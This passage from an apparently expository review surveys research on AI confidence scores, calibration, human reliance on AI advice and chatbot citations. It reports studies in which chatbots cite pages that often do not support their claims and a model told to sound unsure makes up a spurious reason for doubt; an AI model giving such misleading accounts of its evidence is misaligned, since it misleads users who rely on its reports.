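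*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) doesn't assume perfect rationality, which real people lack. Its example is a doctor working with a model that has learned from far more patients but can't know, for example, how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the two take turns stating the probability of an outcome until they roughly agree, and then they learn whether it occurred. The theorem requires *conversation calibration*, which means that among all the occasions when the doctor says 70% just after the model has said 60%, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of figures and for the model's replies to the doctor.

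If both sides meet this condition over a long enough series of patients, they will come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final figures will also be more accurate on average than the figures either began with. For agreement within 10 points in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds per patient, which is again a worst case. Calibration is probably the harder requirement, since few doctors could keep their replies accurate for every pair of figures.

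Two parties can do better together than either would alone and still do worse than their pooled evidence allows. The coin-watchers are conversation-calibrated, since the coins match half the time, but they agree at once and gain nothing. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves a stronger result for perfect reasoners with a common prior. Once they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear function of everything either has seen. A linear function adds up a separate contribution from each fact, which covers a lot of ordinary prediction. The result doesn't help with the coins, because neither coin is informative on its own and the best linear function is therefore a constant 50%.

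With these methods, the parties never share their raw data, as *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) notes. That is a practical advantage over sharing evidence when the data are confidential medical records, or something a doctor can't easily put into words, such as how an abdomen feels.

A probability can also convey much more than a bare answer. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a puzzle in which two agents hold alternate bits of a three-bit code. The chance that a claim is true starts at 50%. It moves up or down by 20 points depending on the first bit, by 15 depending on whether the first two bits agree, and by 10 depending on all three. If the first agent says 70%, the second can infer the first bit, combine it with its own, and say 85% or 55%. The first agent then makes the last adjustment, which gives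 the same figure as pooling their bits. If they exchange only "true" or "false", only the first bit gets through, and their decision differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

The researchers then tried this with language models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each had a map with half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. For three of the four models, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than naming the next move. When the researchers corrected the probabilities using results from other mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model. For GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, much of the gain came from learning the crude rule that the correct move was nearly always down or right.

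The agents did worse when they sent each other more information. When each agent passed on its full written response, including its reasoning, the two models tested solved almost no mazes. This doesn't count against premise 3, because the evidence each agent lacked was the other half of the map, not the other agent's reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it worked alone with the whole map. A chatbot that explains itself at length may likewise be less useful than one that shows the page it relied on.

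### A calibrated score that mixes two kinds of case

Suppose an AI answers 300 questions and says it is 80% confident in each answer. Of these questions, 200 are familiar, and it gets 190 right (95%). The other 100 are unusual, and it gets 50 right (50%). In total it is right on 240 of 300, so its 80% is perfectly calibrated.

A person who is right 70% of the time on both familiar and unusual questions should always follow the AI if they see only its overall score of 80%. If they can tell the two kinds of question apart and know how well the AI does on each, they should follow it on the familiar questions and trust themselves on the unusual ones. They will then get 190 of the 200 familiar questions and 70 of the 100 unusual ones right, or about 87% overall.

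*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a general form of this situation, in which a model and a person are each calibrated with respect to their own grouping of cases. In our example, the AI puts all the questions in one group and the person sorts them into two.

When an AI can tell familiar questions from unusual ones, developers should make its confidence score reflect the difference. If it said 95% on familiar questions and 50% on unusual ones, the person could reach 87% using the scores alone, without reasons. But sometimes only the person can tell, like the nurse who knows about the child's kidney disease. A reason such as "standard dose for children with healthy kidneys" would show her that the chatbot's 85% doesn't apply to this child.

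A calibrated score can be hard for a person to combine with their own judgement, even when they know how confident they are in that judgement. For example, a doctor might lean for or against a treatment before seeing an AI's probability that it will help. The table shows how often the treatment helps in 200 invented cases.

| | AI says 40% | AI says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor leans against** | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
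| **Doctor leans towards** | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since the treatment helps 40 of the 100 patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of benefit and 60 of the 100 to whom it gives 60%. The doctor's hunches also carry information, since the treatment helps 55% of the patients she leans towards treating and 45% of the others. But when the AI and the doctor are both favourable, it helps only 40%. This could happen if one misleading symptom tends to persuade both at once. The best policy is to treat whenever they disagree and never when they agree, which is right in 150 of the 200 cases. Hardly any doctor would think of this policy. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat when either the AI's number or her own hunch becomes more favourable can be right in at most 140.

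Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes, where the right decision leads to a better result than the wrong one. They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which every rational person falls short of the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true chances. "Rational" here means that if a person would act at some level of their own confidence and the AI's, they would also act if both levels were higher.

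That is a narrow sense of "rational". A doctor who had the table would follow it, because the two confidence levels together contain all the information she needs. The theorem therefore supports premise 2 less than it seems to. It shows that calibrated scores can be very hard to use well, not that they leave out information. Evidence could still help, since a doctor who saw that the AI's 60% came from the misleading symptom would understand why two favourable signs were no better than one.

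The authors' own remedy is a better score. A score is *human-aligned* if the chance of a positive outcome never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both go up. They prove that a person who is rational in their sense can then decide optimally. One way to align a score is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the table's example, the doctor would then need no reasons from the AI. She would tell it which way she leans, and it would say 10% or 80% if she leans against treatment, and 70% or 40% if she leans towards it.

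They looked for the effect in existing data on 471 Americans who judged paintings, sarcasm, photos of cities and people's incomes with an AI's advice. The advice improved people's judgements in all four tasks, but people with advice beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. This is weak evidence for the effect, because the four tasks differ in many other ways.

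A later experiment is more convincing. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruited 703 people to play a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and could change their guess after seeing the AI's confidence. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers varied which cards they saw. In the badly aligned group, players saw too many red cards when the pile had fewer red cards than the AI's confidence implied, and too few when it had more.

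Players whose first guess wasn't the best one switched to the best guess more often in the two better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. A fourth group saw the misleading cards with a realigned AI score, which improved final guesses by only about 2 points. Changing what people saw had a larger effect than changing the score, but a developer can usually change only the score. The researchers expect that more data would allow a better correction.

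Alignment also makes it easier to learn how to use an AI's stated confidence. Someone with three levels of confidence who works with an AI that states whole percentages from 0 to 100 faces 303 combinations, and without alignment may have to learn what to do in each. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, prove that the person's expected losses while learning then need not depend on how many levels the AI uses. They assume that the person always finds out what happened, even after deciding not to act, but a doctor who sends a patient home often doesn't find out.

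### When the person has nothing to add

In all three examples, the person knows, or might know, something the AI doesn't. Without such knowledge, a calibrated score can be all the person needs. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge in their 2023 paper that if the decision depends only on the AI's confidence and that confidence is calibrated, the best policy is a simple cut-off.

Suppose a parent with no medical training learns from a well-calibrated AI that their child's stomach pain has a 30% chance of being appendicitis. The parent should take the child to hospital if missing a case would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless trip, because 0.7 divided by 0.3 is about 2.3. Knowing which symptoms led to the 30% wouldn't change the calculation. For someone in this position, premise 2 is false, and the general case for well-tested scores without reasons is strongest.

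The position is less common than it sounds, though. The parent may know that the child has already had her appendix out. A cut-off is also only the best use of a given score, so a score with better discrimination would still help the parent more.

### Missing information and misused information

People who do badly with an AI's advice may lack information, or they may have it and use it badly. More evidence is the obvious remedy for the first problem but may not help with the second. Guo and colleagues, whose definition of reliance came up earlier, offer a way to distinguish the two problems.

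The *rational baseline* is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by always following the AI or always following the person's own first answer, whichever scores better. The *rational benchmark* is the best score that decision-maker could expect after seeing the case, the AI's recommendation and the person's first answer. The gap between these scores is the most that combining the AI's recommendation with the person's answer could add.

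In the example with 300 questions, the baseline is 80%. If nothing in the questions distinguishes the familiar from the unusual, the benchmark is also 80%. A person who scores 80% has then done as well as possible, and falls 7 points short of 87% because the questions lack the necessary information. If the questions do show the difference, the benchmark is 87%, and a person who still scores 80% has misused the available information.

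Guo and colleagues applied this to earlier experiments, including one by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In that experiment, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the people that their judgements could add almost nothing, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI work well together. The results give some support to plain numbers, because telling people how accurate the AI was helped them distinguish its good advice from its bad advice more than highlighting the words behind its verdict did.

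In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as good as the people at questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Together they beat the baseline but fell far short of the benchmark. People followed the AI a little too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and none of the kinds of explanation tested reduced that loss significantly. The benchmark is calculated as if the experiment's data were the full truth, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker would do, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

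*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where people judged videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total available information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only 30%, less than half of what they would have captured by copying the AI.

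These results count against some kinds of reason more than others. Guo and colleagues note that an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's recommendation learns nothing from an explanation computed from those two things. Highlighting words in a hotel review, for example, might save a real reader some effort, but it adds no new facts because the whole review is already on the screen. A page from a drug reference that the nurse hasn't read does add new facts, as does a note that the chatbot assumed healthy kidneys.

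## How people use a bare confidence score

People mostly respond to a bare score in the right direction, following an AI more when it states high confidence. Whether they also make better decisions depends on how good the score is and on what they know that the AI doesn't.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants saw eight facts, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half the participants also saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the AI's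 real accuracy.

Participants who didn't see the score switched to the AI about equally often at every level of its hidden confidence. Those who saw it switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. The same was true of participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its prediction. But showing the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

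This is probably because participants had little to add to the AI's predictions. They were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI did better on average even where its confidence was lowest. Participants could correctly tell from a low score that the AI might be wrong, but their own guesses were no better on average. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already. The researchers tried to give half the participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the AI, but this lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit, because each of its eight versions had only nine participants.

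Telling people an AI's general track record doesn't guarantee that they will follow its answers. Cohen and colleagues told participants that their AI had been right about 76% of the time, but participants who had seen its answers still got only 49.8% right. The surer participants had been of their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting answer from the AI. Each extra point on the confidence scale cut the odds of switching by about 42%.

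### When the score is too high or too low

A bare score can help more when people and the AI make different mistakes. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people judge whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

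People recognised about 65% of these photos unaided. With the well-calibrated score, and no reasons from the AI, they improved by 11.9 points to roughly 77%, which was also better than the AI did alone. The other two groups gained only about half as much.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether a warning would help. The researchers told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos.

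| AI's average confidence (it was right 70% of the time) | Warned? | Rate of switching to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without a warning, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% recognised the underconfident one. Most thought the scores were about right. With the warning, about three quarters gave the correct description. (The other quarter got it wrong even though they had ticked a box to confirm that they understood it.)

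The warning made people follow the overconfident AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People trusted the AI's answers less as well as its confidence scores, when the sensible response would have been just to subtract ten points from each score. Their trust in its predictions was 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 among people who got no warning, although the AI was just as accurate. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap.

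Labels can mislead people in much the same way as percentages. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles. A scripted AI then suggested an answer, which was right half the time, and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the label fitted the outcome (high and right, or low and wrong), but by only 2 points where it didn't.

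The researchers call these puzzles "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but by that standard, every error a perfectly calibrated AI made at 90% confidence would count as miscalibrated. The result is better read as showing what happens when a label is a good or bad guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Even so, the size of the gap is uncertain, because the two sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

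The participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 on a four-point scale of usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87. Whether the confidence label matched the outcome made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 compared with 2.09).

### The confidence heuristic

People also take a human adviser's confidence as a sign that the adviser knows what they are talking about, a habit called the *confidence heuristic*. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found evidence for it by having people compare two financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities and to think him more knowledgeable, even though he was overconfident.

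Relying on confidence is often reasonable, since people who know more are usually more confident. It goes wrong when advisers face no consequences for sounding confident and nobody checks whether they are right. Fregosi and colleagues cite *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) as evidence that people rely on confidence most when they have no clear information about accuracy. In that research, confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could readily see how accurate they had been. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in paying to see these advisers' records.

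Confidence can make people less credible once they are shown to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people judge witnesses in a mock trial. At first, people found the more confident witness more believable. But once both witnesses were shown to have made a mistake, people found the one who had been less sure about that point more credible. That witness had warned people of a possible error, while the other's mistake gave them reason to doubt everything else that witness had been sure about.

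### After a run of confident errors

AI systems also lose credibility this way, and regain it slowly. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right, then learned whether it was. The questions were about invented facts, so participants could rely only on the confidence score and their past experience of the AI.

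In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its right answers usually had higher confidence than its wrong ones. Another group saw ten such questions, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. After the errors, this group bet less than the control group (about 5 cents on average, compared with 7) and won less (4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2).

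People's judgement recovered better than their willingness to bet. In the last 20 questions, those who had seen the five errors were right about the AI 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%. But they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. Some caution was reasonable, since an AI that has been confidently wrong five times in a row may do it again, and people can't tell from a bare score whether the cause has gone away.

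A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but their winnings dropped almost as low, to 4.2 cents per question.

Mistrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people cut their bets most on that subject, but they bet less on the other one too. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, was almost the same in every version of the game because a few bad answers hardly change an average across 60 answers. A developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

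### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to correct a misleading score if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the scores meant. The AI was right half the time in each of four versions.

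| How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | People's accuracy in the first 10 trials | In the last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

The researchers describe the learning with a model that works in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 2.2. The model assumes that

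log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the stated confidence,

where b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its score. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A person with those values takes a stated 50% to mean about 65%, and a stated 90% to mean about 89%.

After each trial, the model calculates the surprise, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the chance the person had given the AI of being right. It changes b by a fraction of the surprise, and w by another fraction of the surprise multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. Suppose the AI states 90% and is wrong, so the surprise is about −0.89. With the average fractions for people who had the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The person now takes a stated 90% to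 mean about 82%, and a stated 50% to mean about 55%. By the end of the 50 trials, average b in this group had fallen to −1.9, so a stated 50% meant about 13%.

Many people didn't learn to use the reversed score. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who learned ended with a w of about −2.15, which means they took high confidence as a sign of error. The rest ended with a w close to zero. They had stopped believing the score but hadn't worked out that they could use it backwards. Few developers would ship a reversed score, but the result suggests that people will also struggle with other counterintuitive rules, such as the one in the earlier example, where the doctor should treat only when she and the AI disagree.

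These results look much more encouraging than those of Li and colleagues, whose warning didn't help, but the task was easier in several ways. People got feedback on all 50 answers, rather than only ten practice answers. They had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that a perfect learner would have been right 97% of the time. Someone who uses an AI at work may wait weeks to find out whether an answer was right, or never find out.

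### Confidence in words

Chatbots often give no figure for their confidence, so people have to judge it from how the chatbot writes, which they do badly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models that are long out of date. In the first set, participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

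The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' ordinary writing didn't convey this information to readers, whose estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

In the second set, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, regardless of their internal confidence. They also varied the length from a bare "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to explanations of around 100 words. Readers were more confident when the wording was surer. They were also more confident when the text was longer, though the extra length made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

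A model told to sound unsure could also make up a reason for doubt. One such model was asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. It correctly answered "velocity", but then said the carts might be moving in different directions. A reader who knows some physics can dismiss that doubt, but to anyone else it looks like a reason for low confidence.

The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across those experiments, they went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the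 census experiment, people knew when to doubt the AI but didn't have a better answer themselves.

How much people rely on confident wording also depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer thousands of exam questions and include a phrase expressing confidence. They then gave bilingual speakers, 45 per language, hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and had them choose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Multiplying how often confidently worded answers were wrong by how often participants relied on confident wording gives a rough estimate of how often such an answer would be both wrong and believed. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

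| Language | GPT-4o wrong when its wording was strong | People relied on strong wording | Wrong and believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. Still, the Japanese results show why translating a chatbot's phrases isn't enough. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. That doesn't necessarily make it safer, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Presumably this is because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and a weaker sign of doubt.

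Leaving out confidence also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on an answer with no expression of confidence even more than on one that begins with "I'm certain".

### Which failures a reason could fix

Several of these failures have causes other than missing reasons. In the city experiment, scores that averaged ten points too high or too low lowered people's accuracy by about five points. A developer could correct such scores by comparing past scores with past results. Giving reasons would be a poor substitute, because someone inspecting the evidence for one photo would be unlikely to discover that scores in general run ten points high. When a model's writing doesn't reflect its internal probabilities, the obvious remedy is also to state the confidence rather than add a reason, though users interpret the same percentage in conflicting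 ways.

Even when scores are well calibrated, people can't tell which of the answers with the same score are right. A score with better discrimination would help, but only as far as the AI can tell right answers from wrong ones. Beyond that, someone like the nurse needs evidence she can compare with what she knows about the child.

Evidence might also help after an AI has made several confident errors. If people could see that the wrong answers all rested on one bad source, they could distrust that source and keep using the rest. None of the experiments on miscalibrated scores tested this. Zhang and colleagues ran a small follow-up in which nine participants saw a chart instead of a score. The chart showed how much each fact about a person had raised or lowered the AI's prediction. Participants followed the AI about equally often whether its hidden confidence was high or low, as did people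 who saw neither a score nor a chart. Nine participants are too few to settle much, and the chart explained the prediction using facts that were already on the screen.

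## Sources as the reason

Chatbots that show evidence usually show it as links to web pages. A link helps the nurse only if the page supports the answer and she reads it.

### From search to citation

A chatbot with web search usually turns the question into search queries and gets back a set of pages, each with an identifier. The language model then reads the text of those pages along with the question. It puts identifiers after the claims in its answer, and the interface turns them into links. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how such systems assign citations, includes the instructions for its own version. Under these instructions, the model must search before answering, cite only identifiers that the search returned, use only the pages provided, and state what information is missing instead of guessing.

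The model generates the identifiers as text, just as it generates the claims, so this process doesn't guarantee that a linked page supports the sentence before the link. Some systems write the answer first, then look for links.

A model that can search doesn't always do so. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models through developer interfaces. One model, gpt-5.4-mini, searched for only half of its requests. When it didn't search, it cited nothing but still wrote substantive answers, averaging more than 1,300 characters. Across the three models, 19.8% of answers had no citation, compared with 7.3% of answers from consumer products.

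Even a good citation shows only that a page supports a claim. Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse to give 150 mg and links to a page that gives the dose as 10 mg per kilogram. The page doesn't show that the child weighs 15 kg, that her kidneys are healthy or that this is the right drug for her. If an answer depends on five such claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Verifying one of them raises that chance to only 81%.

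A chatbot's links can also omit sources that disagree with its answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research showing that the pages a system displays are not a complete record of the pages it retrieved. If the chatbot read a second reference with a lower maximum dose and left it out, the nurse couldn't tell from the links.

A citation normally explains a chatbot's answer rather than its confidence. To explain why it is 85% confident in a dose, the chatbot would have to add, for example, that three references agree on the dose and a fourth sets a lower limit.

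### How often the page supports the claim

*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of systems that write long research reports, gives an example of two ways to measure an answer's citations. The answer has seven citations, and the cited page supports the statement in four of them, so its *citation accuracy* is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten cases where a page supports one of the answer's statements, and the answer cites four of them, so its *citation thoroughness* is 4/10. Readers are sent to pages that don't help when accuracy is low, and they miss links that would have helped when thoroughness is low.

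*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy for 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. Software extracted each claim with its link and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The researchers adjusted this judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. The table gives five results.

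| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

About half of the on-topic pages GPT-5.4 cited didn't support the claim, and neither did about a fifth of those Claude Opus 4.5 cited. Nearly all the links lead to a real page about the right subject, so a reader learns very little by confirming only that. To check the claim, the reader has to find the relevant sentence on the page.

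More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the judge also failed claims when it was uncertain. The software treated a link at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, though the link may have been for only some of them. Newer models may also do better. But the figures would have to be very wrong for a link to be good evidence that someone has checked the claim.

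### Sources compared with explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence on how sources affect people's decisions. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they saw the mistake by looking at the sources. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

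The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know that. It gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. The final one assumes people would respond the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time.

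| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong ones by about 5. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. A good reason should have the effect that sources had, but other remedies have had difficulty producing it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people AI advice with a disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or as hints without a direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making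 people rely less on the AI overall, even when its advice was useful.

When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources raised users' agreement with it from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit. With a more accurate AI, though, the combination would give the best results. On these figures, it would do better than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, because users would have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to accept. A developer whose AI is nearly always right could therefore use persuasive explanations to raise users' overall accuracy while making users worse at catching the AI's errors.

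Even with sources, people agreed with most of Theta's wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was barely better than chance. This was partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

Most participants (189 of 308, or 61%) also never clicked on a source link, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. People clicked in 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. People also did slightly better when they had links but didn't click than when they had no links, which suggests that reading the pages may not explain the whole benefit.

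The links were unusually good. They came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and when the researchers checked them, every page was real and relevant, and the information tended to be accurate. To get sources for Theta's wrong answers, the researchers had asked Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct. It evidently still returned pages that readers could use to discover the error, so the sources met the condition of sensitivity. Clicking would presumably help less with links like those in the audit by Onweller and colleagues.

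Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also gave people something to inspect, because they contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't.

Theta never stated how confident it was, so the experiment shows that good sources help people judge an answer, but not whether they help people judge if a stated confidence of 85% is reliable.

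### Trust from links that nobody opens

Even if people rarely open links, the links might still affect them by making an answer look well researched. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random ones that the system had found for other people's questions.

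People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. People checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. A quick look apparently removed the unearned trust, though the people who checked may already have been suspicious.

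People also rarely click on links in ordinary chatbots. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but clicked on only about 12% of them. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample is small, but the result fits the larger experiments.

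People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and about 95% said they verify its answers some of the time. The most common methods were looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources. Asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common. Both results can be true, since someone who checks one answer in ten verifies some of the time.

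Checking also seems to be partly habit. In an experiment with six questions, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted outside websites (ones the AI hadn't linked to) for every question, and 63 never did. People used these websites more than the AI's own links. Using them takes more work but can be a better check, because the AI didn't choose them.

### What people take "85%" to mean

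Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about designs for showing confidence and sources. One design put "85%" under a chatbot's answer about a medicine. Some interviewees took such a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence as proof that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to check it herself. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

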